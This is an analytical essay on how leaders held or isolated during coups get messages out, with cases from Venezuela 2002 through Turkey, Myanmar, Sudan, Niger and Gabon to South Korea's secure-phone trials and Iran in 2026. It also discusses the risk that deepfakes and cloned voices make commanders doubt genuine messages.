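In *Fidel ordered Chávez's 'Rescue'* (Ramonet 2006), Fidel Castro says that Chávez's captors allowed him one telephone call. Chávez told his daughter María Gabriela that he had not resigned and asked her to spread the news. She rang Castro, who had her repeat the story for Cuban television and played the recording to foreign reporters, and CNN broadcast it. Castro says that loyal officers in Venezuela heard the report, and that he then spoke to two of them by telephone and urged them to find and rescue Chávez.

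Castro had an interest in making himself central to the rescue, but the call itself has better support. The Cuban mission to the United Nations mentioned it in a *Letter dated 12 April 2002*, before anyone knew that Chávez would return. Caracas Chronicles also recalls CNN interviewing a woman who said she was Chávez's wife and denied that he had resigned. By the usual account, Chávez later wrote the same denial in a note, and a soldier smuggled it out of the naval base where Chávez was being held. The note is dated 13 April, so loyal officers could have heard his denial from his daughter a day earlier.

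The denial mattered because the new government had little else to make it look lawful. Its head, the businessman Pedro Carmona, dissolved the National Assembly and the supreme court, and offended the army's commander by giving the defence ministry to an admiral. He also left the presidential guard, which supported Chávez, in control of Miraflores, the palace he was trying to govern from. Castro recalls instead that the guard withdrew and later reoccupied the building. In both versions, soldiers loyal to Chávez controlled the palace by 13 April. When a crowd gathered outside that afternoon, Carmona realised that the guard would not disperse it, and he fled.

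General Raúl Baduel, who commanded the paratroop brigade at Maracay, organised Chávez's return. By most accounts the brigade was the best-trained unit in the army, and no other commander wanted to fight it. Chávez was back in the palace early on 14 April.

Venezuela's private television stations had refused to report any of this on the 13th. Viewers with satellite dishes could follow it on Colombian radio and CNN's Spanish service, while most others saw films and baseball. Caracas Chronicles concludes that the crowds came out because they sensed that the officers were bringing Chávez back. Wilpert, who sympathised with Chávez, argues instead that the demonstrations inspired the officers to act. The Los Angeles Times (2002) reported that Carmona resigned hours after thousands had surrounded the palace, which fits either view. On both accounts, soldiers who already supported Chávez had to decide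 to restore him, and his telephone call gave them a good reason to.

### Turkey, July 2016

Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the president of Turkey, was at the resort of Marmaris when a group of officers tried to overthrow him on the night of 15 July 2016. They seized the state broadcaster, TRT, and made a presenter read their statement. But they did not control the telephone and internet networks, as The Intercept's *Turkey's President Survives Coup Attempt* (2016) points out. Erdoğan made a video call to CNN Türk, a private channel, and the presenter held her phone up to the camera while he asked people to go into the streets.

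Unlike Guaidó's tweets, the broadcast made it common knowledge among officers that Erdoğan was free and fighting back. He therefore depended on the television channel as much as on his phone. Soldiers forced the channel off the air only later, when the coup was already failing. The Intercept also notes that his government had closed private news channels that criticised him. If it had closed more, he would have had fewer ways to appear on television that night.

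His appeal also spread by other routes. openDemocracy's *Minarets and cell towers are our bayonets* describes mosques across the country broadcasting prayers within an hour of it. The War Zone's *The Morning After Turkey's Smart Phone Coup* reports that the government sent text messages to millions of people telling them to resist. MINA News says the president's office sent one such message under Erdoğan's name when internet access began to falter, but the article is a repost, which makes it weaker evidence. Text messages do not need an internet connection, so they could still reach people whose data service had failed. The plotters reportedly coordinated by smartphone too, so shutting down the mobile network would have disrupted their own communications.

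*Mr President?* (2016), an AFP report in The Express Tribune, says many see the video call as a crucial turning point. Researchers have been more cautious. An early article, *The internet and the recent coup attempt in Turkey*, said it was too soon to fully assess the internet's role. Esen and Gumuscu (2017) call popular mobilisation, along with support from the media and the opposition parties, instrumental in defeating the coup. They also stress that mid-level officers led it and miscalculated badly, and that nobody can know how more senior plotters would have done.

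These explanations overlap. Weak plotters needed undecided officers to join them, and the video call made joining look dangerous. But the call probably would not have stopped a united high command, and it drew on a large following that Erdoğan had built over many years.

The plotters' more basic failure, according to the sociologist Kieran Healy in *Facetiming the Coup* (2016), was that they had not captured Erdoğan. "A captive leader cannot give an interview," Healy writes. Erdoğan's success is therefore weak evidence of how useful a phone is to a leader in custody. Healy's rule is also too strict, since Chávez had already got word out from custody through his daughter, and the president of Niger later published an article while under guard.

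### Myanmar and Sudan, 2021

Soldiers who cannot be sure of finding every phone can cut off the whole country instead. Myanmar's army did so on 1 February 2021, when it detained Aung San Suu Kyi, the head of the civilian government, and President Win Myint. The monitoring group NetBlocks (2021) recorded disruptions from about 3 a.m. By 8 a.m. internet connectivity had fallen to half its usual level, in a pattern that suggested a central order. Soldiers also cut telephone lines and state television and radio, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Myanmar's Internet drops amid military coup*. The authorities had practice from shutting down networks in Rakhine and Chin States, where they were fighting insurgents (Human Rights Watch, *Myanmar Military Blocks Internet During Coup*, 2021).

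The cut was incomplete, and some people kept posting about the soldiers and the dead television channels. But most of the public learned of the arrests only when the lines came back at noon, according to Global Voices' *What happened in Myanmar on the first day of the coup* (2021). The army therefore had about nine hours to detain people before most of the country knew.

Deccan Herald's *Myanmar junta blocks internet access as coup protests expand* reported that the new authorities cut access again the following Saturday as protests grew, and that connectivity fell to 16% of normal. Suu Kyi was already in custody, so the second shutdown was probably aimed at the protesters. Plotters may need to isolate a leader only for the hours it takes to arrest her, but protesters can start organising again whenever the network returns.

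In Sudan the army overthrew the civilian half of a power-sharing government on 25 October 2021. It detained the prime minister, Abdalla Hamdok, stormed the state broadcaster and cut internet access. The information ministry, still loyal to Hamdok, announced on Facebook that soldiers had detained him for refusing to support the coup, as AFP reported in SpaceWar's *Armed forces detain PM and other leaders in Sudan 'coup'* (2021). Foreign reporters could read the post at once, but many Sudanese could not because the army had cut their internet access. Wikipedia's *October 2021 Sudanese coup d'état*, a weak source for this, says Hamdok also called on people to resist before soldiers moved him to an unknown place.

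The internet stayed off for 25 days. On 9 November, a Khartoum court ordered the providers to restore it, but the telecommunications regulator ordered them to keep it off. The companies followed the regulator's order for nine days, and service began to return only on 18 November, according to the Internet Society's *National shutdown*. In a coup, a mobile company can therefore become another network administrator that takes orders from whoever controls the regulator.

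People protested in Khartoum despite the shutdown. No soldiers came to free Hamdok, but negotiation and pressure from the protests led the army to reinstate him in November under a deal with its commander. He resigned six weeks later.

Plotters who use a national shutdown also lose the chance to isolate a leader quietly. Everyone in the capital notices a shutdown at once, even if they may not know who is winning, while fewer people notice a cut to a single secure line.

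### Niger and Gabon, 2023

Niger provides the clearest test of what a detained leader can do with a phone. On 26 July 2023 the presidential guard detained President Mohamed Bazoum in his residence, and its commander, General Abdourahamane Tiani, took power. Bazoum kept a telephone and spoke to foreign leaders and officials, including the American secretary of state. In early August *The Washington Post* published an article in which he called himself a hostage. According to Africanews' *Niger* (2023), Niger's ambassador in Washington told the Associated Press that he and Bazoum spoke every day, and that the president was sitting in a dark basement, where he answered calls.

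Bazoum's lawyers said that his captors had cut off the electricity on 2 August, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Niger’s Bazoum being detained in secret location, say lawyers* (2023). One of his advisers told The New York Times that until a Thursday in October he could still reach allies and lawyers on a phone that his guards had not confiscated. That Thursday was 19 October, the day the junta said it had foiled an escape attempt, an accusation his lawyers rejected, according to DW's *Niger* (2023). The lawyers also date the confiscation to October 2023 in EWN's *UN says ousted Niger leader 'arbitrarily' detained* (2025). Bazoum had therefore kept a working phone for about twelve weeks after losing power.

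In that time he reached presidents, diplomats and newspaper readers around the world, but no force in Niger moved to free him. The army command had backed the coup the day after it began, saying it wanted to avoid bloodshed. ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, threatened to restore him by force but did not. Two years later he was still a prisoner in the presidential palace, with no access to his family or lawyers, according to Human Rights Watch's *Niger* (2025).

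The guards may have missed the phone at first, but they almost certainly knew about his article. They may have let him keep the phone so they could listen in, or because foreign governments wanted proof that he was alive. They evidently did not think his calls would bring him back to power, and took the phone only when they claimed he was trying to escape with outside help.

President Ali Bongo's government shut down Gabon's internet for the election of 26 August 2023 and barred several foreign news outlets, according to The Record's *Internet access in Gabon restored after post-election coup*. Officers seized power on 30 August, hours after the authorities had declared Bongo the winner, and announced on state television that they were detaining him. Internet access returned after the coup, so people in Gabon could go online and watch the deposed president ask for help.

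In a video that spread online that day, Bongo sat in his residence and asked friends around the world to "make noise". He said that his son and wife were elsewhere and that he did not know what was going on. His office had asked a communications company to circulate the clip, according to MyJoyOnline's *Gabon President Bongo calls on friends to make noise over coup*. The Star's *Gabon's detained president Bongo appeals to foreign allies for help* (2023) reported that a public relations firm that had worked on his campaign confirmed the video was authentic. The confirmation was useful because many people had disputed his 2019 video address.

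In the video, Bongo spoke English, though Gabon's official language is French. He was evidently appealing to foreigners, and he gave Gabonese soldiers no instructions. The African Union suspended Gabon, but General Brice Oligui Nguema, who commanded the Republican Guard that had protected Bongo, became transitional president. The new authorities released Bongo but did not return him to office, according to Global Voices' *Gabon transitional president inaugurated as ousted president released* (2023).

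### Being heard and being rescued

| Case | Who held the leader | Official lines | Private phone | Audience reached | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela 2002 | Rebel officers | Unavailable in custody; state television off the air the night he fell | Mobile before his surrender, one permitted call afterwards | Daughter, then Cuban television, CNN and loyal officers | Back in office after two days |
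| Turkey 2016 | Nobody | Plotters held state television but not the telephone or internet networks | Video call | National television audience | Stayed in office |
| Myanmar 2021 | Army | Telephone, internet and state broadcasts cut | No known use | None known on the day | Stayed deposed |
| Sudan 2021 | Army | Internet cut, state broadcaster stormed | Unclear | Foreign media, through a loyal ministry | Reinstated under a deal, then resigned |
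| Niger 2023 | Presidential guard | Guards held the residence | Kept until 19 October | Foreign leaders, lawyers and newspaper readers | Still detained in July 2025 |
| Gabon 2023 | Republican Guard | Officers held state television | Video sent out, device unknown | Viewers online, mostly addressed in English | Released but not restored |

Bazoum could speak to the outside world for far longer than Chávez could, but Chávez had a paratroop brigade and the palace guard on his side. Besides a way to speak, such as a telephone, a leader needs armed people who will act on what they hear.

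Some made-up numbers show how the two combine. Suppose that a detained leader's supporters will try to free him only if his message reaches them:

P(rescue attempt) = P(message arrives) × P(they act after hearing it)

With a private phone, the chance that the message arrives rises from 0.2 to 0.9. If armed supporters who hear it would act with probability 0.5, the phone raises the chance of a rescue attempt from 0.10 to 0.45, or 350 more attempts per thousand leaders. If they would act with probability only 0.05, the chance rises from 0.01 to 0.045, or 35 more attempts per thousand.

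The formula treats the supporters' willingness to act as fixed, but Singh's reasoning implies that it can change. A public appeal can raise both probabilities, while a private call to an ambassador raises neither among the troops at home. This helps explain why one short appearance on Turkish television seems to have achieved more than the twelve weeks of calls from Niamey did, although Erdoğan also had the large advantage of being free.

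In these cases, the guards' control over the leader matters more than who ran the official lines. Only Niger and Gabon closely fit the definition of a palace coup, and in both the leader's own guards detained him and could take his phone at any time. In Niger they waited until October to take it, and the delay did them no harm that is obvious from outside.

These are selected cases, and two palace coups are too few to give a rate of success. Journalists notice a president who appears on a phone screen or writes from a basement, but they have much less to report when guards take the phone in the first minute. The record therefore probably overstates how easily a captive leader can get a message out. Failed plots are also under-recorded, which may hide some of the cases where a phone helped a leader most. A leader who hears a rumour on his private mobile and rings a loyal colonel in time may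 stop a coup before anyone outside the palace knows about it, and his government has good reason to keep it quiet.

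## South Korea's secure phones, 2024 to 2026

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to take over the National Assembly. Lawmakers and citizens barricaded the entrances. Within two and a half hours the Assembly voted to demand an end to martial law, according to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*. The episode lasted about six hours.

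Yoon's attempt to stop parliament from working was a self-coup, and nobody cut him off from his government. The case is useful because his protective agency, the Presidential Security Service, also administered the encrypted phones he shared with ministers, generals and police chiefs. Outsiders rarely learn how such a network operates, but after the self-coup failed, a series of criminal trials examined who could get a phone, who could erase one and who kept the call records.

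### A spare phone for a retired general

The agency decided who could join the network by issuing the handsets. Kim Yong-hyun, the defence minister, had once headed the agency. According to the charges reported in Newspim's *'노상원에 비화폰 지급' 김용현 前 장관, 항소심도 무죄 주장* (2026), he obtained an extra phone the day before martial law by pretending it was for his own use, then gave it to Noh Sang-won, a former head of the Defense Intelligence Command who held no office. Prosecutors regarded Noh as an unofficial planner of martial law, and he later received 18 years in prison for his part in it.

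On 19 May 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Kim Yong-hyun to three years. It convicted him of obstructing official duties by fraudulent means, for interfering with the agency's management of its phones, and of instigating the destruction of evidence, for telling an aide to destroy documents just after martial law ended. The Asia Business Daily's *Former Minister Kim Yonghyun Sentenced to 3 Years in First Trial* reports the court's view that an administrator remains responsible for a secure phone after issuing it.

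Kim Yong-hyun appealed. At the first hearing, on 11 August, his lawyers argued that no regulation prohibited giving secure phones to civilians and that nobody had proved he meant to pass this one to Noh, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Former Defense Minister Kim Yonghyun Denies Guilt in Second Trial*. Prosecutors asked for five years. No appeal verdict had been reported by early December.

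If the trial court was right, the agency was a victim. It controlled which handsets could connect, but it relied on the official who collected a handset to say who would use it. Its ledger listed Noh's phone as a spare for the minister.

Noh could have called the minister on an ordinary mobile phone, but the secure phone encrypted his calls and probably also kept them out of a commercial company's records, which police can usually obtain with a warrant. The agency kept the secure network's records, and for months it refused to let investigators search for them.

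### The remote logout of 6 December

Three days after martial law, the agency used a "remote logout" function to delete the user data of Yoon, National Intelligence Service first deputy director Hong Jang-won, and Seoul police chief Kim Bong-sik. A police investigator compared the result to a factory reset on an ordinary phone and said someone had done it by accessing the server, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Police Complete Acquisition of Secure Phone Server in Insurrection Case*.

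All three phones were potential evidence. Yoon was a suspect, and Kim Bong-sik later received ten years in prison for his role in the insurrection. Hong was a witness against Yoon. He had told his superior, Cho Tae-yong, about Yoon's instruction on arresting politicians. NewsTomato's *'국회에서 위증 혐의' 조태용…항소심서 '징역 2년6개월'* (2026) reports that in August 2026 an appeal court found that Cho had falsely denied this and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison on that and other charges. An administrator who can wipe any handset on a network can therefore remove a leader's words from his own phone and those of the people he spoke to.

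Yoon was still president when the agency logged him out of his secure account on 6 December. This did not isolate him. His deputy security chief later testified that Yoon phoned him twice the next day, presumably on another handset or a new account.

### Security measure or destroyed evidence

Park Jong-jun, the agency's chief, had approved the deletion. Prosecutors charged him with destroying evidence, and on 21 May 2026 the Seoul Central District Court acquitted him.

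The court accepted that the agency had a real security problem. Hong's phone screen had appeared in the media, exposing the president's ID on the network. The head of the agency's support headquarters and other staff proposed deleting the accounts, and Park consulted Cho, the intelligence chief, before acting. The court viewed the deletion as a security measure that followed the agency's manual and was the most effective option staff had considered. It said a better method might have existed, but that this did not prove Park intended to destroy evidence.

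The court considered Seoul police chief Kim Bong-sik's phone separately. Park had told an aide to ask for it back. The court found the circumstances unusual but concluded that Park had only arranged to collect the phone and had not ordered anyone to delete its records, according to Financial News' *Former PSS chief Park Jong-jun acquitted in first trial* (2026).

The judges also considered that Park had not taken similar action against Cho Ji-ho, the national police chief, and had not cooperated when his deputy, Kim Seong-hoon, asked him to delete military commanders' data. They also took into account that when Yoon told him to delete the data of users outside the agency, Park effectively refused and said the data would disappear automatically, as The Asia Business Daily's *Park Jongjun, Former Presidential Security Chief, Acquitted in First Trial* reports.

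An example with made-up numbers shows why these refusals mattered. Suppose a judge initially thinks Park was equally likely to want to protect the network or to conceal evidence. After the president's ID leaked, a chief who wanted to protect the network would delete the account with probability 0.8, and one who wanted to conceal evidence would do so with probability 0.9. The deletion then raises the probability of concealment only from 50% to 53%. If the protective chief would refuse Yoon's further order with probability 0.7 and the concealing chief with probability 0.2, the refusal lowers the probability of concealment from 53% to 24%.

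But Park's refusal may deserve less weight than this, because of the reason he gave. A chief who wanted the data gone and believed it would soon delete itself could also have refused and waited. If a chief intent on concealment would have refused with 60% probability, the chance of concealment is 49%, close to the judge's starting estimate.

On 14 October 2026 the Seoul High Court overturned Park's acquittal and sentenced him to one year in prison, according to The Korea Times' *High court overturns acquittal of ex-PSS chief over phone data deletion* (2026). The special counsel, the independent prosecutor in charge of the martial law cases, had asked for three years. The High Court found that Park knew the phones had actually been used and that the deletion would erase the information on them. It concluded that he had accepted the loss of evidence by approving the deletion anyway, according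 to Segye Ilbo's *‘尹 비화폰 삭제’ 박종준, 2심서 유죄로 뒤집혀*.

The court also rejected his security argument, finding that even if he had wanted to prevent a breach, deletion was neither urgent nor unavoidable, according to SBS's *'윤석열 비화폰 삭제' 박종준 전 경호처장 2심 징역 1년…1심 무죄 뒤집혀*. No Supreme Court ruling on the case had been reported by early December.

The two courts largely agreed about why staff proposed the deletion but disagreed about how much a security reason can excuse. The trial court looked for a purpose of destroying evidence and found none. The High Court considered it enough that Park foresaw the loss and accepted it. On that view, the same command can both protect secrets and conceal evidence, and an administrator with a genuine security reason can still be guilty if he had time to find a less destructive method. The agency might, for example, have copied the call logs before wiping the handsets.

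The High Court's approach seems better suited to this kind of network than the trial court's. Nearly every deletion on a secure system has a plausible security reason, so an administrator who wanted to hide something would usually have one. The trial court's approach still has some merit, because officials who run a president's phones sometimes have to act quickly on a leak, and they may hesitate if a court can later punish them for choosing the standard remedy.

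### The commanders' call logs

Another dispute was over the call records of three military commanders. Kim Seong-hoon, the deputy chief, testified at Yoon's trial about Yoon's calls of 7 December. In the first, Yoon asked about the rules for operating secure phones. In the second, he asked how often the server deleted its records, and Kim Seong-hoon told him every two days. Yoon later asked whether they should just leave the phones of people under investigation as they were, and said, "We need to take action."

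Kim Seong-hoon then told Kim Dae-kyung, the head of the support headquarters, to take security measures. He insisted he had not ordered anyone to delete records, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Yoon Says "What Is Kim Keonhee?... You Should Call Her 'First Lady'*. At his own trial, he argued the measures were a response to the users' suspension from duty.

The Seoul High Court rejected this on 28 October 2026. It found that the instruction was either to delete the call logs or to keep investigators from seeing them. The court relied on the support chief's statements and on documents agency staff wrote at the time, and noted that the instruction went against the agency's usual practice, as Newspim's *'尹 체포영장 집행 방해' 박종준 전 경호처장, 항소심서 징역 4년→3년…1년 감형* reports.

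Yoon told the court that nobody had deleted the records. Even if that is true, it would not clear him, because he was charged with ordering the deletion. Berry's DW report *South Korea* (2026) lists "wiping official phone data" among the crimes in Yoon's first conviction. OhmyNews' *'윤석열 호위무사' 김성훈 전 경호차장 징역 5년* describes the offence more precisely as ordering the deletion of the commanders' records.

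Yoon also disputed the two-day rule, saying an earlier security chief had told him the logs stayed on the system until a change of administration. On 29 May 2025 police finished collecting the server data, which included call records going back to 1 March 2024. Either the server did not erase its records every two days, or the police could recover what it had erased. Not knowing which would be a serious weakness for a president, because the logs show whom he called and when. Chun Doo-hwan's wiretaps in 1979 gave the plotters the conversations themselves, and AI systems' logs could likewise preserve a leader's instructions word for word.

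### Refusing the search

Investigators needed the agency's consent to get this evidence. Under Articles 110 and 111 of South Korea's Criminal Procedure Act, nobody may search a place that requires military secrecy without the approval of the person in charge. The agency used this rule to turn away the police and the Corruption Investigation Office for High-ranking Officials, and also refused a search by prosecutors who had a court warrant.

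At the end of January 2025, the Presidential Security Service gave prosecutors its ledger of phones issued and returned, which covered the phones of Yoon, Kim Yong-hyun, three commanders and Noh. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Security Service 'Voluntarily Submits' Yoon and Kim Yong-hyun's Secret Phone Release*, the agency chose which materials to submit. It finished handing over the server data about eight weeks after the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office on 4 April. The timing suggests that access depended partly on who was president, although the police had also been pressing for the data for months.

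The Supreme Court has since made it harder for the agency to refuse searches. Yoon argued that investigators needed the security chief's approval to search the presidential residence, which he called a military facility. The court ruled in July 2026 that the chief had given no valid grounds for blocking them, according to The Korea Herald's *Supreme Court upholds Yoon’s 7-year sentence for obstructing arrest*. The ruling was about a residence, but a future chief who refuses access to a phone server would probably have to give better reasons too.

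### The sentences up to December 2026

On 9 July 2026 the Seoul Central District Court convicted four agency executives of obstructing Yoon's arrest in January 2025, when guards barricaded the residence with vehicles. Choi (2026), in *Presidential Security Service executives receive prison terms at the first trial*, reports that the agency's legal officer had repeatedly told Park and Kim Seong-hoon there was no basis for blocking the warrant. Kim Seong-hoon's conviction also covered the commanders' call logs. The court acquitted Kim Shin, the most junior of the four, on some charges because prosecutors had not sufficiently proved that he colluded with the others.

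The High Court reduced two of the sentences on 28 October, as The Korea Times' *Appellate court reduces ex-PSS chief's sentence to 3 years* (2026) reports. Three of the four sentences became final in early November, but Kim Seong-hoon appealed to the Supreme Court, according to The Korea Times' *3-year prison term finalized for ex-PSS chief for obstructing Yoon's arrest* (2026).

Only one of Yoon's cases includes a conviction over the phones. In January 2026 the trial court gave him five years for obstructing his arrest, ordering the deletion of the commanders' records, fabricating official documents and violating seven cabinet members' right to deliberate on martial law. It acquitted him of charges over false statements to foreign media and of some charges over a false martial law document. In April the High Court convicted him over the statements, found that he had also violated the right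 of two more cabinet members, and raised the sentence to seven years, according to The Korea Herald's *Yoon Suk Yeol's sentence rises to 7 years in prison on appeal*. The Supreme Court upheld that sentence on 9 July.

His heaviest sentence is life in prison for insurrection, which the trial court imposed in February 2026. On appeal, the special counsel again asked for the death penalty and called martial law a self-coup, as SBS's *특검, '내란 우두머리' 윤석열 2심에서도 사형 구형* reports. The High Court is due to rule on 26 January 2027, according to Newspim's *'내란 우두머리' 윤석열, 내년 1월 26일 항소심 선고*.

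In a third case, Yoon was accused of sending drones over Pyongyang around October 2024 to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. An appeal court cut his sentence in that case from 30 years to 23 on 4 December 2026, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026).

| Defendant | Charges | First trial | Appeal | Status in early December 2026 |
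|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim Yong-hyun | Obstructing official duties by fraud (Noh's phone); instigating destruction of evidence (documents) | 3 years | Began in August | No reported appeal verdict |
| Park Jong-jun | Destroying evidence (6 December deletion) | Acquitted | 1 year | No reported Supreme Court ruling |
| Park Jong-jun | Obstructing Yoon's arrest and related charges | 4 years | 3 years | Final |
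| Kim Seong-hoon | Obstructing the arrest and related charges; instigating abuse of authority (commanders' call logs) | 5 years | 5 years | Before the Supreme Court |
| Lee Kwang-woo, head of the bodyguard division | Obstructing the arrest and related charges | 2 years 6 months | 2 years | Final |
| Kim Shin, in charge of security for the president's family | Obstructing the arrest and related charges, with some acquittals | 1 year, suspended for 2 | Unchanged | Final |
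| Yoon Suk Yeol | Obstructing his arrest, ordering the deletion of phone records, and other charges | 5 years | 7 years | Final |
| Yoon Suk Yeol | Leading an insurrection | Life | Ruling due 26 January 2027 | Pending |
| Yoon Suk Yeol | Benefiting the enemy; abuse of authority (drones) | 30 years | 23 years | Appeal ruling issued 4 December |

### The same powers against a president

The agency's leaders mostly used these powers on Yoon's behalf, but officials who wanted to remove a president could use them too. They could log him out of his account, study his call records to see which generals he was likely to call, and wipe those generals' phones. They could then cite military secrecy to keep investigators out.

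They could also claim that the president's ID had leaked. That excuse would be harder to dismiss than the rock slide cited at Foros, because the manual covers leaked IDs and the remedy is to delete the account. A technician who received that order during a palace coup might see nothing unusual in it.

Requiring a second, independent official to approve any deletion of the president's account might help. Park did consult Cho, the head of another agency, but Cho had his own reasons to worry about an investigation into martial law. Giving a court or parliament a copy of the logs would be a stronger check on concealment, but it would increase the risk of leaks and would not stop anyone from disconnecting the president.

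Staff may resist, and some did in this case. The High Court thought Park's resignation in January 2025 had made the guards noticeably less willing to block the second warrant, and about 3,000 police officers then got through and arrested Yoon. But a barricade needs many guards, each of whom can decline to take part, while a remote logout may need only one senior official's approval and a technician who believes he is following the manual.

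## Proving that an unseen leader is speaking: Gabon 2019 to Iran 2026

Nobody in Seoul doubted that the calls on Yoon's secure phones came from Yoon. In Gabon six years earlier, people who watched their president's video address disagreed about whether they had really seen him. Iranians have had even less evidence to judge by since Mojtaba Khamenei became supreme leader in March 2026, because he communicates with them only through written messages and few people can check who writes them.

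### Ali Bongo's New Year address

Ali Bongo, the president whom Gabonese officers deposed in 2023, fell ill during a visit to Riyadh in October 2018. His office first blamed exhaustion. Rumours that he was dead or incapacitated spread for weeks, until his vice president said in December that he had suffered a stroke. At New Year the government released a video address of about two minutes that Bongo had recorded while recovering in Morocco.

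The address was supposed to end the rumours. But Bongo's face hardly moved, he seldom blinked, and he sounded different from his earlier speeches. Some Gabonese, including the opposition politician Bruno Ben Moubamba, suggested it was a deepfake, a video in which AI generates or replaces someone's face or voice.

Before dawn on 7 January 2019, a small group of soldiers under Lieutenant Kelly Ondo Obiang seized the state radio station in Libreville and called on people to rise up. Loyal forces retook the building within hours, killed two of the rebels and captured Ondo Obiang.

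Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist, told the magazine *Mother Jones* that year that Bongo's speech and appearance did not match his other videos, but that he could not reach a definite verdict. Later forensic analyses found no sign of manipulation. That does not quite prove that the video was genuine, because analysts can only look for known traces of forgery. Bongo's stroke is stronger evidence that it was, since it explains his stiff face and altered speech. He also returned to Libreville later that month and stayed in power for another four and a half years.

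Ondo Obiang said on the radio that the address had strengthened doubts about Bongo's ability to do his job. A soldier could reach that conclusion from a genuine video of a sick man, so some accounts overstate the role of the suspicion when they say a suspected deepfake set off the coup attempt. Releasing the video was a risk even if everyone accepted it as real, and a leader's staff may prefer no video to one that shows how ill he is.

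### Cloned voices

Major Remer changed sides in July 1944 because he recognised Hitler's voice on the telephone. Software can now imitate a voice from a short recording, and impostors used it several times in 2025 to target senior officials' contacts.

In February, fraudsters phoned wealthy Italians in the name of the defence minister, Guido Crosetto, apparently using a clone of his voice, and asked for money to free kidnapped journalists. Massimo Moratti, a former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent them almost a million euros. In May, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that someone was impersonating Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, to senators, governors and business executives. Some of them heard a voice like hers. Some became suspicious when the caller asked questions about President Trump that Wiles should have been able to answer. The same month, the FBI warned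 that impostors were sending AI-generated voice messages in the names of senior American officials.

In June another impostor posed as Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, on the messaging service Signal. According to a State Department cable obtained by *The Washington Post*, the impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, and left voice messages for at least two of them. American officials said the attempts had failed.

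These impostors were outsiders who used ordinary phones, so a careful recipient could notice an unfamiliar number. A network administrator who joined a palace plot could make a call in a cloned voice appear to come from the leader's own secure handset, so both the voice and the handset would seem genuine. Plotters inside the palace would also know which subjects the leader had discussed that week, which the person imitating Wiles evidently did not.

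### When a genuine message no longer helps

After hearing nothing for several hours, the commander in the silence calculation thought there was a one-third chance that the leader was still in control. Suppose a message then arrives in the leader's name. If the leader is in control, he gets a message out with probability 0.5. If he is not, only a forgery can arrive, with probability 0.01.

P(in control | message) = (1/3 × 0.5) / (1/3 × 0.5 + 2/3 × 0.01) = 0.96

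Out of 300 such nights, the leader is in control on 100 and sends a message on 50 of those. The commander receives a total of two forgeries over the other 200 nights. Since 50 of the 52 messages he receives are genuine, he goes back to obeying.

Now suppose forging has become so easy that a false message arrives with probability 0.5 when the leader has lost control. The commander receives 50 genuine messages and 100 forgeries, so his belief that the leader is free stays at one third. A free leader who speaks to him truthfully that night cannot raise that belief, even if nobody has forged a message.

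The commander in this example obeys if he thinks the leader is more likely than not to be in control. He stops obeying if he expects a forgery on one in four of the nights when the leader has lost control, because he would then receive 50 genuine messages and 50 forged ones. Commanders can thus disregard a genuine message even when the probability of a forgery on such nights is only 0.25.

Forgery also changes what a commander can infer from continued silence. At a forgery probability of 0.01, continued silence lowers his estimate that the leader is still in control from 33% to 20%, since most leaders who remain silent have lost control. At 0.5, his estimate stays at 33% whether he hears a message or not. The higher forgery probability is slightly better for a leader who cannot speak and much worse for one who can.

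The numbers depend on both whether the plotters can forge a message and whether they are willing to. A false order can ruin them if the leader then appears in person to deny it, so plotters who have not caught him may hesitate. The damage is also limited to leaders whose status is already in doubt. A commander who was 90% sure would still be 90% sure after a message he considered worthless, and would keep obeying.

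### Letters by motorcycle

American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February 2026. The Assembly of Experts, a body of senior clerics, chose his son Mojtaba to succeed him on 8 March, according to ABP Live's *Who Controls Iran After Khamenei?*. The supreme leader has authority over the armed forces, the judiciary and state broadcasting. Reuters' *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* reports that Mojtaba had the backing of the Revolutionary Guards, who serve alongside the regular army, defend the clerical system and protect the supreme leader. It also reports that, according to senior sources, the strike on his father disfigured Mojtaba's face. By early December the government had released no image or recording of him that outsiders could verify was made after his appointment.

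In April, *The New York Times* described how officials reached Mojtaba Khamenei. Hindustan Times' *Mojtaba Khamenei in touch with Iranian regime via letters through human chain* and ANI's *Mojtaba Khamenei commands Iran via secret "human chain" of handwritten letters* relay its account. Officials write messages by hand and seal them in envelopes. A chain of trusted couriers carries them by car and motorcycle, along highways and back roads, to his hideout, and his answers return the same way. Guards commanders and senior officials stay away because they fear that Israel would follow them to him.

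According to Bluewin's *Iran's new leader remains a mystery*, the Iran specialist Wilfried Buchta thinks even mobile phones and computers may be banned around Khamenei. That would resemble the rules near Putin, but Putin still has secure telephones. A technician cannot cut Khamenei off by disconnecting a line, and foreign agencies have no signal to trace, but he depends entirely on the people who carry and open the envelopes. Even if a seal stops a motorcyclist from reading a letter, whoever receives the letters at the hideout can still hold one back.

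The April report also said that one of his hands was injured and that lip wounds made it hard for him to speak. Someone else may therefore have had to write down his answers. If so, that person was a gatekeeper with unusual power, because the officials receiving the answers could not phone to check the wording.

When a leader's answers arrive slowly, others have time to act without him. In July, Iranian forces fired on three commercial ships in the Strait of Hormuz, shortly after President Masoud Pezeshkian had finished negotiating an agreement to end the war. According to Ynet's *Shadowy Iran security chief resurfaces to sabotage US deal* (2026), which relays another *New York Times* report, the Guards' commander-in-chief told Pezeshkian he had neither authorised the attack nor known about it. Iranian officials said investigators traced the decision to Hossein Taeb, a former intelligence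 chief who opposed the agreement. American airstrikes followed by the next morning, probably before a courier could have reached the leader and returned.

It is not clear that Khamenei would have stopped the attack. The same officials said Taeb had told him that ending the war was a mistake, which suggests Taeb had some access to him. The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian leadership divided as hard-liners sabotage negotiations* reports that Khamenei later put Taeb in charge of the Basij, the Guards' volunteer militia. Either Khamenei did not hold the attack against him, or someone else made the appointment in Khamenei's name.

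### What has appeared in his name

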